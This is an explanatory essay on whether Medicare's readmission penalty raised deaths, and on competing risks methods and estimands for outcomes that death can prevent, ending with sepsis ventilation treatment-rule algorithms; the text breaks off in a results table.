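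*Thirty-Day Postdischarge Mortality Among Black and White Patients 65 Years and Older* gives an example of deaths and readmissions changing separately. By the time of the fines, the death rate for Black heart attack patients was 1.52 points below its projected level, while the rate for white patients matched the projection. Readmission trends in the two groups were similar, so a difference in readmissions can't explain the lower-than-projected death rate among Black patients.

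To better isolate the penalty's effect, Atul Gupta (not the Gupta of the registry study) compared hospitals with stronger and weaker incentives under the penalty in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (2021). National changes such as the new diagnosis slots affect both groups, so they largely cancel out. Gupta found that hospitals' responses to the penalty explain two-thirds of the fall in readmissions, and that deaths from heart attacks went down. In an earlier version of the paper, Gupta estimated the effects at 5% fewer readmissions and 3% fewer deaths within 30 days.

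Better care is one plausible reason. In *The Effect of Performance Pay Incentives on Market Frictions*, Gupta, David and Kim (2022) found that hospitals passed the incentive on to a large home health care company that looked after their patients. But Gupta (2021) attributes only about half of the measured effect to better quality. The other explanation Gupta examined is that hospitals changed which patients they chose to admit.

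The result for heart attacks is consistent with Wadhera and colleagues, who also found no increase in heart attack deaths. The dispute is about heart failure and pneumonia, and a gain for heart attack patients is weak evidence about patients with those conditions.

Ziedan and Kaestner (2021), in *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Reduce Readmissions?*, found little effect from the penalty. They argue that most earlier studies used methods that can't isolate its effect. Their own method relies on the fact that only excess readmissions add to the fine, so if hospitals respond to the money, a graph of their later readmissions should show a kink where the fine begins.

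They also point out that hospitals may not know how to respond. Doctors have trouble predicting which readmissions they could prevent, and few programs reliably prevent them. The trial reported in *Effects of a Multimodal Transitional Care Intervention in Patients at High Risk* gave high-risk patients extra education before discharge and two phone calls afterwards. It did not reduce readmissions, and slightly more patients died in the group that got the extra help. (The trial tested this form of follow-up care and not the American penalty.)

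A kink design mainly measures the response of hospitals near the threshold. It may understate the program's effect, because a hospital just below the threshold may work as hard as one just above it for fear of crossing over. The estimates have also varied widely. In a preliminary paper with the same type of design, Ziedan (2017) found that penalized hospitals cut heart attack readmissions by 30% and spent 40% more on those patients. If the later, smaller estimate is right, the program kept few people out of the hospital, so it can't have killed many that way.

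### How the penalty could have led to deaths

The penalty could harm patients most directly if emergency doctors sent home people they would once have admitted, such as a patient who comes back short of breath. *Assessment of Hospital Readmissions From the Emergency Department* (Hsuan, Carr and colleagues, 2020) found evidence of this shift in records of 9.9 million patients. The program was associated with a 1.4% decrease in readmissions among discharged patients who returned to an emergency department. The decrease was 1.2% for symptoms that usually call for admission, so the change was not limited to borderline cases.

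Medicare claims from 2008 to 2016 show no rise in deaths among patients who visited an emergency department and went home. Deaths in this group should have risen if emergency doctors were turning away people who needed a bed. The increase in heart failure deaths was among patients who did not seek emergency or hospital care, many of whom had gone into hospice.

Hospitals might also have delayed admissions until the 30 days were up, since a readmission on day 31 carries no penalty. The American College of Cardiology's *Trends in Hospital Readmissions and Mortality Rates* (2019) summarizes a study that looked for a jump at that point. Readmissions and deaths both declined smoothly through day 30, including at hospitals that had paid fines. The study had a better than 95% chance of detecting a jump as small as 0.1%, so deliberate delay around the deadline is very unlikely. The study could not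 detect whether doctors had become a little more reluctant to admit patients on every day of the month, since that would leave no jump.

Extra deaths at home could also have lowered readmission rates without any change in how doctors treat returning patients. In the American College of Cardiology table, heart failure readmissions fell from 23.4% to 21.4% between 2010 and 2014, while deaths after discharge rose from 8.4% to 9.2%. As a rough estimate, if half of the additional people who died would otherwise have been readmitted, and all of those patients died before they could return, their deaths would account for 0.4 points of the 2-point fall, or a fifth.

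The monthly trends in Khera and colleagues imply a smaller share. In the 30 months after the law passed, heart failure readmissions fell by about 2.5 points and deaths after discharge rose by 0.3. On the same assumption, deaths explain about 6% of the fall. Readmissions fell furthest for heart attacks, and deaths explain none of that fall because deaths after discharge did not rise. Scoring deaths as successes is a defect in the measure, but it produced at most a small part of the improvement that Medicare reported.

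### Where the dispute stands

MedPAC still holds that the program reduced readmissions without raising mortality, though it also considers the readmission incentive too large. Critics have shifted somewhat toward arguing that the program is ineffective. In *A Decade of Observing the Hospital Readmission Reductions Program* (2022), Figueroa and Wadhera called for retiring it as "an Ineffective Policy". In *Health care policy that relies on poor measurement is ineffective* (2023), Sheehy, Locke and colleagues made a similar complaint about how the program measures readmissions.

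Researchers outside the original argument still treat both questions as open. *Unplanned 30-day readmissions, comorbidity and impact on one-year mortality*, a 2023 study of heart failure in Western Australia, describes an ongoing debate over whether efforts to reduce readmissions harm patients. *Outpatient Follow-Up Visits to Reduce 30-Day All-Cause Readmissions*, a 2024 review, notes continuing controversy over whether the program reduces readmissions. CMS has meanwhile added sepsis to the program.

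The case for harm is weakest for heart attacks, where several methods show that deaths stayed level or fell. It is also weak for pneumonia, because the rise in deaths after discharge disappears once deaths in the hospital are included. The case is stronger for heart failure. Raw deaths rose even when deaths in the hospital and after discharge were counted together, and the registry's clinical data did not show that patients were sicker. The studies that found no effect can't rule out an increase of a few tenths of a percentage point, which would mean many deaths across hundreds of thousands of admissions a year. But the rise began before the law, and nobody has traced it to a decision that a hospital made because of the penalty.

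Better statistical analysis of the same records is unlikely to settle whether the penalty increased deaths. The law applied to nearly every large hospital in the country at once, so there is no comparable group of hospitals that was not subject to it. Small rural hospitals were exempt, but they treat different patients. Comparing hospitals that had more to lose with those that had less shows only how their responses differed. If every hospital became slightly slower to readmit people, those comparisons would miss the harm. It would appear only in the national death rate, mixed with the effects of the audits, the growth of hospice and everything else that changed after 2010.

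## Measuring an event that death can prevent

A hospital can calculate two readmission rates from the same records. One is the share of all discharged patients who came back within 30 days. The other is an estimate of the share who would have come back if nobody had died. Medical journals publish both, and a rise in deaths affects them very differently.

### From hazards to a readmission rate

*Competing risks and the clinical community* treats each patient as starting in one state, here at home after discharge, and leaving it for one of two absorbing states, readmission or death. The *cause-specific hazard* of readmission is the rate of return among patients still in the starting state, meaning alive and not yet readmitted. If T is the time of whichever event comes first, then for a very small interval Δ:

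λ₁(t) = P(readmission between t and t + Δ, given T ≥ t) ÷ Δ

The hazard of death without readmission, λ₂(t), has the same form. Together the two hazards determine how many patients are still at home. Statisticians call that share *overall survival*, although here a readmission ends it just as a death does:

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ [λ₁(u) + λ₂(u)] du)

To be readmitted on day u, a patient must get to day u without either event and then return. Multiplying those two chances and adding up the days gives the *cumulative incidence function*, the share of all discharged patients who have returned by day t:

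F₁(t) = ∫₀ᵗ λ₁(u) S(u) du

*Competing Risks* (Lindqvist, 2006) derives the same formulas for machine parts that can fail in several ways. The death hazard affects F₁ through S(u), because more deaths leave fewer people who can return.

If both hazards are constant, S(u) is exp(−(λ₁ + λ₂)u), and the integral has a simple solution:

F₁(t) = λ₁ ÷ (λ₁ + λ₂) × [1 − exp(−(λ₁ + λ₂)t)]

The term in square brackets is the share of patients who have had either event by day t. The fraction in front is the proportion of those events that are readmissions.

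Suppose patients are readmitted at a rate of 0.008 a day and die at a rate of 0.003 a day. Over 30 days, 28.1% are readmitted or die, and 8/11 of those first events are readmissions, so the cumulative incidence of readmission is 20.4%. If the death rate rises to 0.010 and nothing else changes, 41.7% are readmitted or die, but only 8/18 of the first events are readmissions, so the cumulative incidence of readmission falls to 18.5%.

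Meanwhile, deaths before readmission rise from 7.7% to 23.2%. Per 1,000 patients, that is 19 fewer readmissions and 155 more deaths. Patients who are alive on any given day return at the same rate as before, so the hospital has not become better at keeping people well.

### What the Kaplan–Meier method does with the dead

Analysts have to estimate these quantities from counts. The *Aalen–Johansen estimator* of cumulative incidence replaces the integral with a sum over the days on which someone returned:

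F̂₁(t) = sum over days up to t of Ŝ(just before that day) × readmissions that day ÷ patients at risk that day

Many analysts instead use the *Kaplan–Meier complement*, which treats patients who die as censored:

1 − product over days up to t of (1 − readmissions that day ÷ patients at risk that day)

Suppose a hospital discharges ten patients. Two die on day 4, two are readmitted on day 10 and one is readmitted on day 20. The Aalen–Johansen estimate is 0.8 × 2/8 + 0.6 × 1/6, or 30%, which matches the three patients out of ten who were readmitted. The Kaplan–Meier complement is 1 − 6/8 × 5/6, or 37.5%. It is higher because it treats the two deaths as missing data, so each of the eight survivors counts as 1.25 patients and the three readmissions count as 3.75.

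The remaining patients can reasonably represent those who have moved abroad. If one of the six patients still at home on day 15 emigrates, the Aalen–Johansen estimate also redistributes that patient's weight among the other five and rises to 32%.

With constant hazards, the Kaplan–Meier complement is 1 − exp(−λ₁t). In the example above, it is 21.3% whether the death hazard is 0.003 or 0.010 per day.

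The two methods can give very different results. Austin, Lee and Fine (2016), in *Introduction to the Analysis of Survival Data*, followed 16,237 heart failure patients in Ontario for five years, with death from cardiovascular disease as the target event. The cumulative incidence was 36.8%, but the Kaplan–Meier complement was 43.0%. If the higher figure is read as the share of these patients who died of cardiovascular disease, it includes about 1,000 deaths that never occurred. Austin and colleagues also describe a study of older women in which a standard model classed 18% as at high risk of coronary heart disease, while a model that allowed for deaths from other causes classed only 8% as high risk.

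### Why neither rate is a safe objective

Deaths that prevent the event lower its cumulative incidence, just as they lower Medicare's measure, and using the correct estimator doesn't change that. Cumulative incidence accurately describes what happened, and it is probably the more useful of the two rates for a patient planning the next month. But it isn't something to minimize without also looking at deaths.

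A hospital judged on the Kaplan–Meier complement would not be penalized for the 155 extra deaths. The measure seems safer because it stayed at 21.3% while deaths tripled, but it did so only because the example assumes that the patients who died were no more likely to return than the rest.

Suppose instead that half of the patients are frail and return at a rate of 0.012 a day, the other half return at 0.004, and only the frail ones die. If nobody died, 20.8% of all patients would return within 30 days. The Kaplan–Meier complement is 20.3% when frail patients die at 0.006 a day and 19.4% when they die at 0.020 a day, so deaths now improve this score too.

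Nobody can check from the records whether the patients who died were like the rest. Each patient can be thought of as having two dates, the day they would return if they could not die and the day they would die if they could not return. The records contain only the earlier one. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that a model in which the two dates are unrelated can reproduce any observed pattern of events exactly. Infinitely many models in which the dates are related can do the same. A good fit is therefore no evidence that the dates are unrelated, and adding more patients would not change this.

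The error can be large. Tsiatis gives an invented example of an animal exposed to two diseases whose risks are linked. With the stronger of the two links considered, 61% of animals would live to age 5 (in arbitrary units) if the first disease were the only danger. The usual calculation gives 17%, even with perfect data.

*Competing risks data in clinical oncology* calls the independence assumption "untestable and unjustifiable". Outside knowledge can sometimes justify it, for instance if the deaths are caused by road accidents. But it probably cannot justify the assumption for deaths from heart failure, because a failing heart also makes the measured event more likely.

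Without the assumption, the data give only a range for the rate in a world without deaths. The low end equals the cumulative incidence and applies if none of the patients who died first would have returned within the 30 days. The high end applies if all of them would have. Lindqvist attributes these bounds to Peterson. In the constant-hazard example, the range is 20.4% to 28.1% with the lower death hazard and 18.5% to 41.7% with the higher one.

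The Kaplan–Meier complement gives 21.3% for both hospitals, which is within both ranges, by assuming that about 12% of the patients who died would otherwise have come back that month. If half of them would have, as in the two-hospital example, the rates would be 24.3% and 30.1%, and the second hospital would look much worse. Nobody can test such an assumption, and it affects the estimate more when more patients die.

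### The subdistribution hazard

Researchers who compare groups usually report a *hazard ratio*, which is one group's hazard divided by another's. When death competes with the target event, many use a model that Fine and Gray published in 1999. It compares *subdistribution hazards*:

λₛ(t) = λ₁(t) S(t) ÷ [1 − F₁(t)]

The numerator of the subdistribution hazard is the rate of new readmissions as a share of everyone discharged. The denominator is the share of everyone discharged who has not been readmitted, which, as Young and colleagues note, includes patients who have already died. Although this counts the dead as people who might still return, it ties the hazard directly to cumulative incidence, since 1 − F₁(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λₛ(u) du). A group with a lower subdistribution hazard throughout the month therefore always ends the month with a smaller share readmitted.

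The table below applies each quantity to the constant-hazard example.

| Quantity | Question it answers | Death hazard 0.003 | Death hazard 0.010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause-specific hazard of readmission | How fast do patients return while alive and at home? | 0.008 a day | 0.008 a day |
| Overall survival | What share are alive and not yet readmitted on day 30? | 71.9% | 58.3% |
| Cumulative incidence of readmission | What share of everyone discharged returns by day 30? | 20.4% | 18.5% |
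| Cumulative incidence of death before readmission | What share dies first? | 7.7% | 23.2% |
| Kaplan–Meier complement | What share would return if nobody died and the dead were like the rest? | 21.3% | 21.3% |
| Subdistribution hazard on day 30 | How fast do readmissions occur relative to everyone not readmitted, including the dead? | 0.0072 a day | 0.0057 a day |

The subdistribution hazard ratio between the two columns, averaged over the month, is about 0.90, while the cause-specific hazard ratio is exactly 1. So the extra deaths alone produce what looks like a 10% reduction in readmissions.

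Austin and colleagues found the same thing in Ontario. Heart failure patients who also had cancer had an 85% higher hazard of dying from noncardiac causes, so fewer of them lived long enough to die of heart disease. This lowered their subdistribution hazard ratio for cardiac death to 0.82, which could be misread as cancer protecting the heart. Their cause-specific hazard ratio for cardiac death was 0.96, not clearly different from 1.

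The article recommends subdistribution hazards for predicting a patient's outcome and cause-specific hazards for studying causes. A post by Statistical Horizons goes further and argues that the Fine–Gray method is not valid for causal questions, recommending cause-specific hazards instead. But cause-specific hazards don't fully solve the problem, because a treatment can change which patients are still alive to be compared.

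### A ratio of 0.70 in heart failure patients

The 2026 study *Electrolyte abnormalities and clinical outcomes in heart failure patients* used records from a Boston hospital to compare several hundred patients whose sodium or potassium stayed abnormal throughout their stay with about 27,000 others. In the abnormal group, 3.9% were readmitted within 30 days and 15.4% died, compared with 15.3% and 7.0% of the others. The subdistribution hazard ratio for readmission was 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 0.89).

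The study describes this as a "30% lower probability of readmission" after accounting for deaths. Strictly, 0.70 is a ratio of hazards, not probabilities. Applied to a readmission rate of 15.3%, it implies a rate of 11.0%, which is 28% lower, so the error makes little difference here.

The phrase "after accounting for deaths" is more misleading, because a reader could think the model has removed the influence of deaths. The Fine–Gray model keeps patients who die in the calculation and treats them as patients who never return. A ratio below 1 can therefore mean that living patients return less often, that more patients die first, or both. When the study compares age groups, it refers to a "protective effect against readmission", although a patient with twice the usual chance of dying within a month is not protected in any useful sense.

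Deaths can't be the whole explanation, though. In the constant-hazard example, the death hazard would have to rise ninefold, to about 0.027 a day, to lower the ratio to 0.70 by itself, but in Boston the death rate only about doubled. Even if every extra death had prevented a readmission, deaths would account for 8.4 points of the 11.4 percentage-point difference between the groups.

How the study chose its patients may explain some of the rest. An abnormality counted only if it persisted through every measurement, which is more likely in a short stay with few measurements. The abnormal group stayed 5.5 days on average, compared with 20 for the others, and had fewer recorded chronic illnesses, so the two groups may have been different kinds of patients.

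I would not put much weight on the 0.70 itself, because it doesn't fit the study's other results. The study also reports a cause-specific hazard ratio of 0.29 for readmission. Because more of the abnormal group died, the subdistribution ratio should have been slightly below 0.29, not 0.70. The confidence interval is also too narrow for a group in which only 22 people returned. The two models probably used different patients or different definitions, or one of them contains an error. The higher death rate is easier to believe, although it too shrank as the study adjusted for more differences between the groups.

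*Safe homecoming intervention after hospital discharge* (Westerling, Taj and colleagues, 2026) reports a more convincing fall in readmissions in a Swedish program. The study included 128 patients aged 75 or older who received a home visit from a doctor and other staff right after discharge, then about two weeks of intensive support. Within 90 days, 20.3% of them were readmitted, compared with 33.6% of 512 matched patients.

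The subdistribution hazard ratio was 0.57 and the cause-specific hazard ratio was 0.55. The two are close, and mortality was if anything lower in the supported group, so deaths did not produce the improvement. Other explanations remain, because staff chose who received the support. Westerling and colleagues call their findings exploratory, and by one year the difference in readmissions was no longer statistically significant.

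### Death after readmission

All of these methods stop following a patient at the first event. But a patient can die after a readmission, though not the reverse, which statisticians call *semi-competing risks*. An analysis of first events therefore discards information about deaths after readmission.

The illness-death model uses that information. It has three hazards, one for each move a patient can make:

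- h₁, readmission among patients who are alive and not yet readmitted
- h₂, death among those same patients
- h₃, death among patients who have been readmitted, which can depend on the time since readmission

In the usual version, each hazard is a baseline rate multiplied by the effects of measured characteristics such as age, and by a *frailty* term, an unmeasured number for each patient that averages 1 across patients. Someone with a frailty of 2 returns and dies at twice the rate of an otherwise identical patient with a frailty of 1. This lets the model represent people who are prone to both events. The problem Tsiatis identified remains, because the estimate of what would have happened to the patients who died first still depends on the assumed form of the frailty.

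*Measuring performance for end-of-life care* (Haneuse, Schrag and colleagues, 2021) applied this model to 17,685 patients with pancreatic cancer from 264 California hospitals. More than half died within 90 days of discharge, and 35% died without being readmitted. Under an analysis like Medicare's, patients discharged to a nursing facility had 37% lower odds of readmission than patients who went home without care. In the illness-death model, they had the same hazard of readmission as patients at home but 3.5 times the hazard of dying before readmission, so their lower odds of readmission were largely due to deaths.

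Hospital ratings changed too. Of the 264 hospitals, 77 went from better than expected on readmissions to worse than expected, and 67 moved the other way. These changes don't prove the new ratings are right. Haneuse and colleagues also expect deaths to matter less for the conditions Medicare currently covers, because fewer of those patients die.

Their readmission measure is also still based on cumulative incidence, so extra deaths can improve it. Reporting a mortality measure next to it protects against misreading, because a hospital with few readmissions and many deaths then falls into a different category from one with few of both. Under the ordinary analysis, 69 hospitals already had good results on readmissions and poor ones on mortality.

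Austin and colleagues advise researchers to report results for every type of event, which in an illness-death model means all three transitions. *The Effect of Rural Versus Urban Residence on Risk of Unplanned Readmission* (Daggy, Perkins and colleagues, 2026) did this for 99,557 older veterans discharged home from US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. In the first 30 days, rural patients had a 5% lower hazard of readmission than urban patients. They also had a 20% higher hazard of dying without readmission and a 19% higher hazard of dying after readmission.

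Rural patients would seem to be doing slightly better if we looked only at readmissions. The extra deaths did not create that difference, since the 5% compares patients who were still alive and at home. Some rural patients who needed a hospital may never have reached one. More than 80% of rural patients lived over half an hour's drive from a VA medical center, compared with about 20% of urban patients. Daggy and colleagues did not design the study to find out why more rural patients died.

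## Choosing which effect the objective should reward

Even if an analyst could estimate every rate in the last section without error, someone would still have to decide which of them a hospital, a drug or a treatment rule should get credit for improving. Statisticians call the exact quantity a study is meant to estimate its *estimand*. When a terminal event is possible, several estimands can look reasonable but lead to opposite conclusions about the same treatment.

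Stensrud, Young and colleagues (2020), in *Separable Effects for Causal Inference in the Presence of Competing Events*, use an invented trial of a prostate cancer drug with these results after three years:

| | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Died of prostate cancer | 100 | 200 |
| Died of something else, such as heart disease | 150 | 50 |
| Alive | 750 | 750 |
| All men | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The drug may have halved the danger from cancer and separately damaged men's hearts. Or it may have done nothing for cancer, and the 100 men it seemed to protect died of heart attacks before their tumors could kill them. The counts fit both explanations equally well, and they still would in a trial ten times as large, where each count would be ten times higher.

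### Four effects of one drug

Let Y = 1 if a man dies of prostate cancer within the three years, and D = 1 if he dies of something else first. Y(1) and D(1) are the values Y and D would take if he were on the drug, and Y(0) and D(0) are the values they would take on placebo. Nobody observes both pairs for the same man.

The *total effect* is the change in the share of all men who die of prostate cancer, for whatever reason:

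P[Y(1) = 1] − P[Y(0) = 1] = 10% − 20% = −10 points

This is a difference in cumulative incidence. A randomized trial with complete follow-up measures it directly, with no further assumptions. But a drug can produce that ten-point difference by treating cancer or by killing men who have it. Longer survival can also make a treatment look harmful. *Generalized Interpretation and Identification of Separable Effects in Competing Event Settings* (Stensrud, Hernán and colleagues, 2020) discusses intensive blood pressure treatment, which may appear to cause kidney injuries partly because it keeps people alive long enough to have them. A health system that minimized kidney injuries could reject such a treatment because it saves lives.

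The *controlled direct effect* is the change in cancer deaths if something prevented every other kind of death:

P[Y(1, D = 0) = 1] − P[Y(0, D = 0) = 1]

To estimate this effect, suppose that the other deaths all come early and are unrelated to the men's cancer risk. On the drug, 850 men then remain and 100 of them die of cancer, or 11.8%. On placebo, 200 of 950 do, or 21.1%, so the effect is −9.3 percentage points. The trial can't test the assumption that the two risks are unrelated, for the reason Tsiatis proved. No other experiment could check the answer either, because, as Stensrud and colleagues point out, nobody has ever proposed a way to prevent all deaths except those from prostate cancer. The drug's heart deaths also don't count toward this score, so a doctor who chose drugs by it would overlook the patients' risk of a fatal heart attack.

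The *survivor average causal effect* is the change in cancer deaths among men who would not die of anything else on either the drug or placebo:

P[Y(1) = 1 | D(1) = D(0) = 0] − P[Y(0) = 1 | D(1) = D(0) = 0]

Statisticians call these men *always-survivors*, although here they survive only the competing event. Restricting the comparison to them removes the distortion, because no heart attack can prevent a cancer death in this group. But they are hard to identify. Analysts usually assume *monotonicity*, meaning here that the drug never prevents a death from another cause. Then 850 of every 1,000 men are always-survivors, and 11.8% of them die of cancer on the drug. On placebo they are mixed in with 100 men whom the drug would have killed, and nobody can tell the two groups apart. Together, the two groups have 200 cancer deaths on placebo. If all 100 of the men whom the drug would have killed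 are among those deaths, the other 100 are always-survivors, and the drug's effect is zero. If none of them are, all 200 are always-survivors, and the effect is −11.8 percentage points.

Even assuming monotonicity, the invented trial only narrows the effect to between 0 and −11.8 points. No experiment could confirm a more exact figure, because it would have to give the same man both treatments. A drug could also have an excellent effect on the men who would survive under either treatment while killing any number of others.

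For the *separable direct effect*, the analyst imagines splitting the treatment into two parts. The drug in the real prostate trial was an estrogen, diethylstilbestrol. It suppresses testosterone, which slows the cancer, and it increases clotting factors, which is thought to be how it raises cardiovascular deaths. If a_Y stands for the testosterone part and a_D for the clotting part, the effect is:

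P[Y(a_Y = 1, a_D = 0) = 1] − P[Y(a_Y = 0, a_D = 0) = 1]

This is the change in cancer deaths from a version of the drug that suppresses testosterone and leaves clotting alone. *Illustrating implications of misaligned causal questions and statistics* gives formulas that show how it differs from the controlled direct effect. In both, l stands for a patient's recorded characteristics, and the analyst computes each risk twice, with and without the treatment, and subtracts:

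Controlled risk = sum over l of P(Y = 1 | a, D = 0, l) × P(l)

Separable risk = sum over l of P(Y = 1 | a_Y, D = 0, l) × P(D = 0 | a_D, l) × P(l)

The extra factor in the separable risk is the chance of not dying of something else. In the invented trial, with no characteristics recorded, the modified drug's risk is 11.8% × 95%, or 11.2%, so the separable direct effect is −8.8 points. The other 1.2 points of the 10-point total effect come from men whom the clotting part killed before they could die of cancer.

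The two direct effects are close here but don't have to be. Frail patients count less in the separable version because they are less likely to avoid the competing death. If a drug helps the frail and harms the robust, one effect can be favorable and the other unfavorable. *Illustrating implications of misaligned causal questions and statistics* found such reversals in a range of artificial settings, though only where both effects were small.

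### When a treatment can be split

Estimating a separable effect from an ordinary trial requires strong assumptions. The testosterone part must not affect other deaths except by preventing or causing a cancer death, and the clotting part must not affect cancer deaths except by preventing or causing a death from something else. The records must also include everything that influences both kinds of death. Smoking probably influences both, so the estimate could be wrong if the trial didn't record it.

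But unlike the controlled and survivor effects, this one could be tested in the future. A trial with four groups could give men both parts of the treatment, neither part, or each part alone. Stensrud and colleagues suggest real treatments that come close to isolating each part. Surgical castration stops testosterone production without raising cardiovascular risk, and a pill that combined estrogen with testosterone might leave only the clotting part.

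Other treatments are much harder to divide. Statins appear to reduce both dementia and death by lowering cholesterol, so the same mechanism would have to belong to both parts. The best separation Stensrud and colleagues could think of was a surgical implant that carries cholesterol past the small vessels of the brain. In the blood pressure example, one part of the treatment acts on receptors in the kidneys and the rest lowers blood pressure. But lower blood pressure affects both the kidneys and survival, so the second part has a mixture of direct and indirect effects.

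In the real estrogen trial, the estimated three-year risk of dying from prostate cancer was 21% on placebo, 14% on estrogen, and 15% on the hypothetical drug without the clotting part. So only about 1 point of the 7-point reduction came from estrogen killing men in other ways. Another method gave risks of 23%, 17% and 18%, with the same 1-point difference. The confidence intervals are wide, and the analysis adjusted only for age, daily activity, hemoglobin and previous cardiovascular disease. Still, the best guess is that estrogen did slow the cancer.

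*Illustrating implications of misaligned causal questions and statistics* estimated both direct effects from this trial. The estimates were similar for two years, after which the controlled effect became more extreme. The controlled estimate relied on giving one patient a weight of 14 to stand in for patients who had died, whereas the largest weight in the separable estimate was 3.4.

None of this makes estrogen a good treatment. In the reanalysis by Young and colleagues, 89 men died in each group of the real trial, and a doctor can prescribe only the whole pill. The separable effect is useful to a company deciding what drug to develop next, but a patient deciding whether to take the existing drug needs to know its effect on deaths from all causes.

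### The regulators' five strategies

Drug regulators have faced the same choice. In 2019 the International Council for Harmonisation, which coordinates drug rules between countries, issued guideline E9(R1), and regulators in Europe, the United States and China have since implemented it. It asks trial designers to plan for *intercurrent events*, such as death or stopping the drug early, which happen after treatment starts and change what the outcome means or whether it exists. The guideline lists five strategies for handling them. The table applies each to the invented trial, drawing on the comparison by Hernán and colleagues.

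| Strategy | Treatment of a man who dies of heart disease | Nearest effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | He stays in his assigned group, as a man who did not die of cancer | Total effect | −10 points |
| Hypothetical | The analyst estimates what would have happened had he lived | Controlled direct effect | −9.3 points, if the two risks are unrelated |
| Principal stratum | He is outside the group of interest | Survivor average causal effect | Between 0 and −11.8 points |
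| Composite variable | His death counts as a bad outcome, like a cancer death | Total effect on a different outcome | 0 |
| While on treatment, or "while alive" | Only his data from before death count | Usually the controlled direct effect | −9.3 points, on the same assumption |

The treatment policy row works only because the outcome is a yes-or-no event, which the analyst can record as "no" for a man who has died. An outcome truncated by death, such as quality of life, has no value to record for him. The separable direct effect has no counterpart among the five.

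Hernán and colleagues criticize the guideline. They argue that designers should describe the trial that would answer their question before listing intercurrent events. They also object that "while on treatment" is an instruction for handling data and doesn't define an effect. In their view, the principal stratum strategy isn't directly relevant to decisions, because no doctor can tell which patients belong to the stratum.

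Two competing companies with identical data could both follow the guideline faithfully, yet one could report a benefit of ten points and the other none. The guideline requires them to state which question they answered, but it doesn't specify which question a patient would want answered.

### From measuring effects to choosing treatments

An estimate that answers the wrong question may mislead a careful reader, but an algorithm that searches for the treatment rule with the best score will repeat the mistake thousands of times. Two recent papers develop such algorithms to decide which patients with sepsis should get mechanical ventilation. Both use MIMIC-III, a public database of more than 40,000 intensive care patients treated at one medical center between 2001 and 2012. Both measure success by the patient's SOFA score 48 hours after sepsis began. The score rates organ failure (higher is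 worse), and patients who have died by then don't have one.

Park, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating and Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Truncation by Death*, study rules with two decisions, one for each 24-hour period. A *dynamic treatment regime* is a rule of this kind, which chooses each treatment from the patient's history so far. Each patient has four possible fates, depending on whether they would survive with no ventilation, ventilation in only one of the periods, or ventilation in both. The objective for a rule π is the average outcome among patients who would survive in all four cases:

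V(π) = E[Y(π) | survives under every sequence of treatments]

where Y is the negative of the SOFA score, so that higher is better. To estimate V, Park and colleagues assume monotonicity, here meaning that ventilation never costs a patient's life. Anyone who would survive without ventilation is then an always-survivor. They also assume *principal ignorability*, under which always-survivors have the same average outcomes as other survivors with the same history and treatment. The objective becomes a weighted average:

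V(π) = E[w(X) × m(X, π)] ÷ E[w(X)]

Here m(X, π) is the expected outcome for surviving patients with starting characteristics X who follow the rule, and w(X) is the chance that a patient with those characteristics would survive without ventilation. A patient with a 90% chance of surviving unaided therefore counts nine times as much as one with a 10% chance. Most doctors would set priorities for life support in nearly the reverse order.

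The algorithm fits separate models for who gets ventilated, who drops out of the records, who survives, and how survivors fare. It combines them so that the estimate stays accurate in large samples even if certain models are wrong. It then considers rules that ventilate when a weighted sum of a patient's characteristics is above zero, and searches for the one with the highest estimated V. In simulations with 2,000 patients, the learned rule made the right decision for always-survivors 99.2% of the time, compared with 98.7% for a standard method that treats deaths as dropouts.

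On the real records, for patients with a starting SOFA score above 8, the learned rules also came closer than the standard method's rules to the best achievable value. That comparison is somewhat circular, because the same estimator produced the "best achievable value." The learned rule favored ventilation for older and heavier patients in the first period and no ventilation for most patients in the second.

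Under the paper's monotonicity assumption, withholding ventilation can never save a life. It kills anyone who would have survived only with ventilation, but those deaths don't lower V because the people who die were not always-survivors. Park and colleagues attribute the second-period result to the risks of ventilation. If those risks include death, the assumption fails, and so does the method for working out who the always-survivors are.

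They do suggest ways to bring survival back in. A hospital could apply the rule only to patients whose estimated chance of being an always-survivor is above, say, 95%, and ventilate patients who need it to live. Or the algorithm could choose the rule that maximizes:

V(π) + λ × (1 − S(π))

where S(π) is the share of patients alive at a chosen time under the rule and λ sets how much survival matters. The paper calls the second term a penalty on mortality. But 1 − S(π) *is* mortality, and the formula adds it to something the algorithm maximizes. If two rules have the same V and λ is 1, a rule under which 20% of patients die scores 0.1 higher than one under which 10% die. This is surely a slip, and a minus sign fixes it, but a program that used the printed formula with a positive λ would be looking for deaths.

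### A floor under survival

Huang and Jiang (2026), in *Policy evaluation and learning with partially identified utility under truncation by death*, make survival part of the problem from the outset. They consider a single decision and a yes-or-no outcome, whether the SOFA score at 48 hours was no worse than at the start. They keep monotonicity but drop principal ignorability, so the data give only a range for always-survivors, as in the prostate example.

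Suppose that among 100 patients of a certain type, 80 survive with ventilation and 60 survive without it, and that half of the survivors do well in each case. The 80 ventilated survivors consist of 60 always-survivors and 20 *protected* patients, whom ventilation saved. Of the 40 ventilated patients who do well, as many as 20 could be protected patients. So between 20 and 40 of the 60 always-survivors do well with ventilation, compared with 30 without it, and we can't tell from these figures whether ventilation improves their organ function.

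Because the true value is uncertain, the algorithm compares each rule π with a benchmark rule b, such as current practice. It picks the rule whose worst possible shortfall against the benchmark is smallest:

minimize over π: the largest possible value of V(b) − V(π)

subject to: B(π) ≥ B(b)

V is again the average outcome among always-survivors, and B is the share of protected patients who survive under the rule. The constraint means the learned rule can't save fewer protected patients than the benchmark does.

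For each type of patient, the algorithm calculates the worst-case and best-case gain in outcomes from ventilation, and divides both by the chance that ventilation saves the patient's life. For the patients above, the gain is between −10 and +10 per 100 and the chance is 20 in 100, so the two ratios are −0.5 and +0.5. The algorithm ventilates the patient if both ratios are above a cutoff, doesn't if both are below it, and otherwise does whatever the benchmark would have done. The cutoff starts at zero. If this rule saves too few protected patients, the algorithm lowers the cutoff, which adds ventilation where it worsens outcomes least for each life saved.

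Huang and Jiang tested this on 1,429 patients with starting SOFA scores above 10, of whom 861 had received ventilation.

| Benchmark | Never ventilate | Follow the benchmark | Always ventilate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilate nobody | 1,377 (same as the benchmark for most) | – | 52 |
| Ventilate half at random | 37 | 1,338 | 54 |
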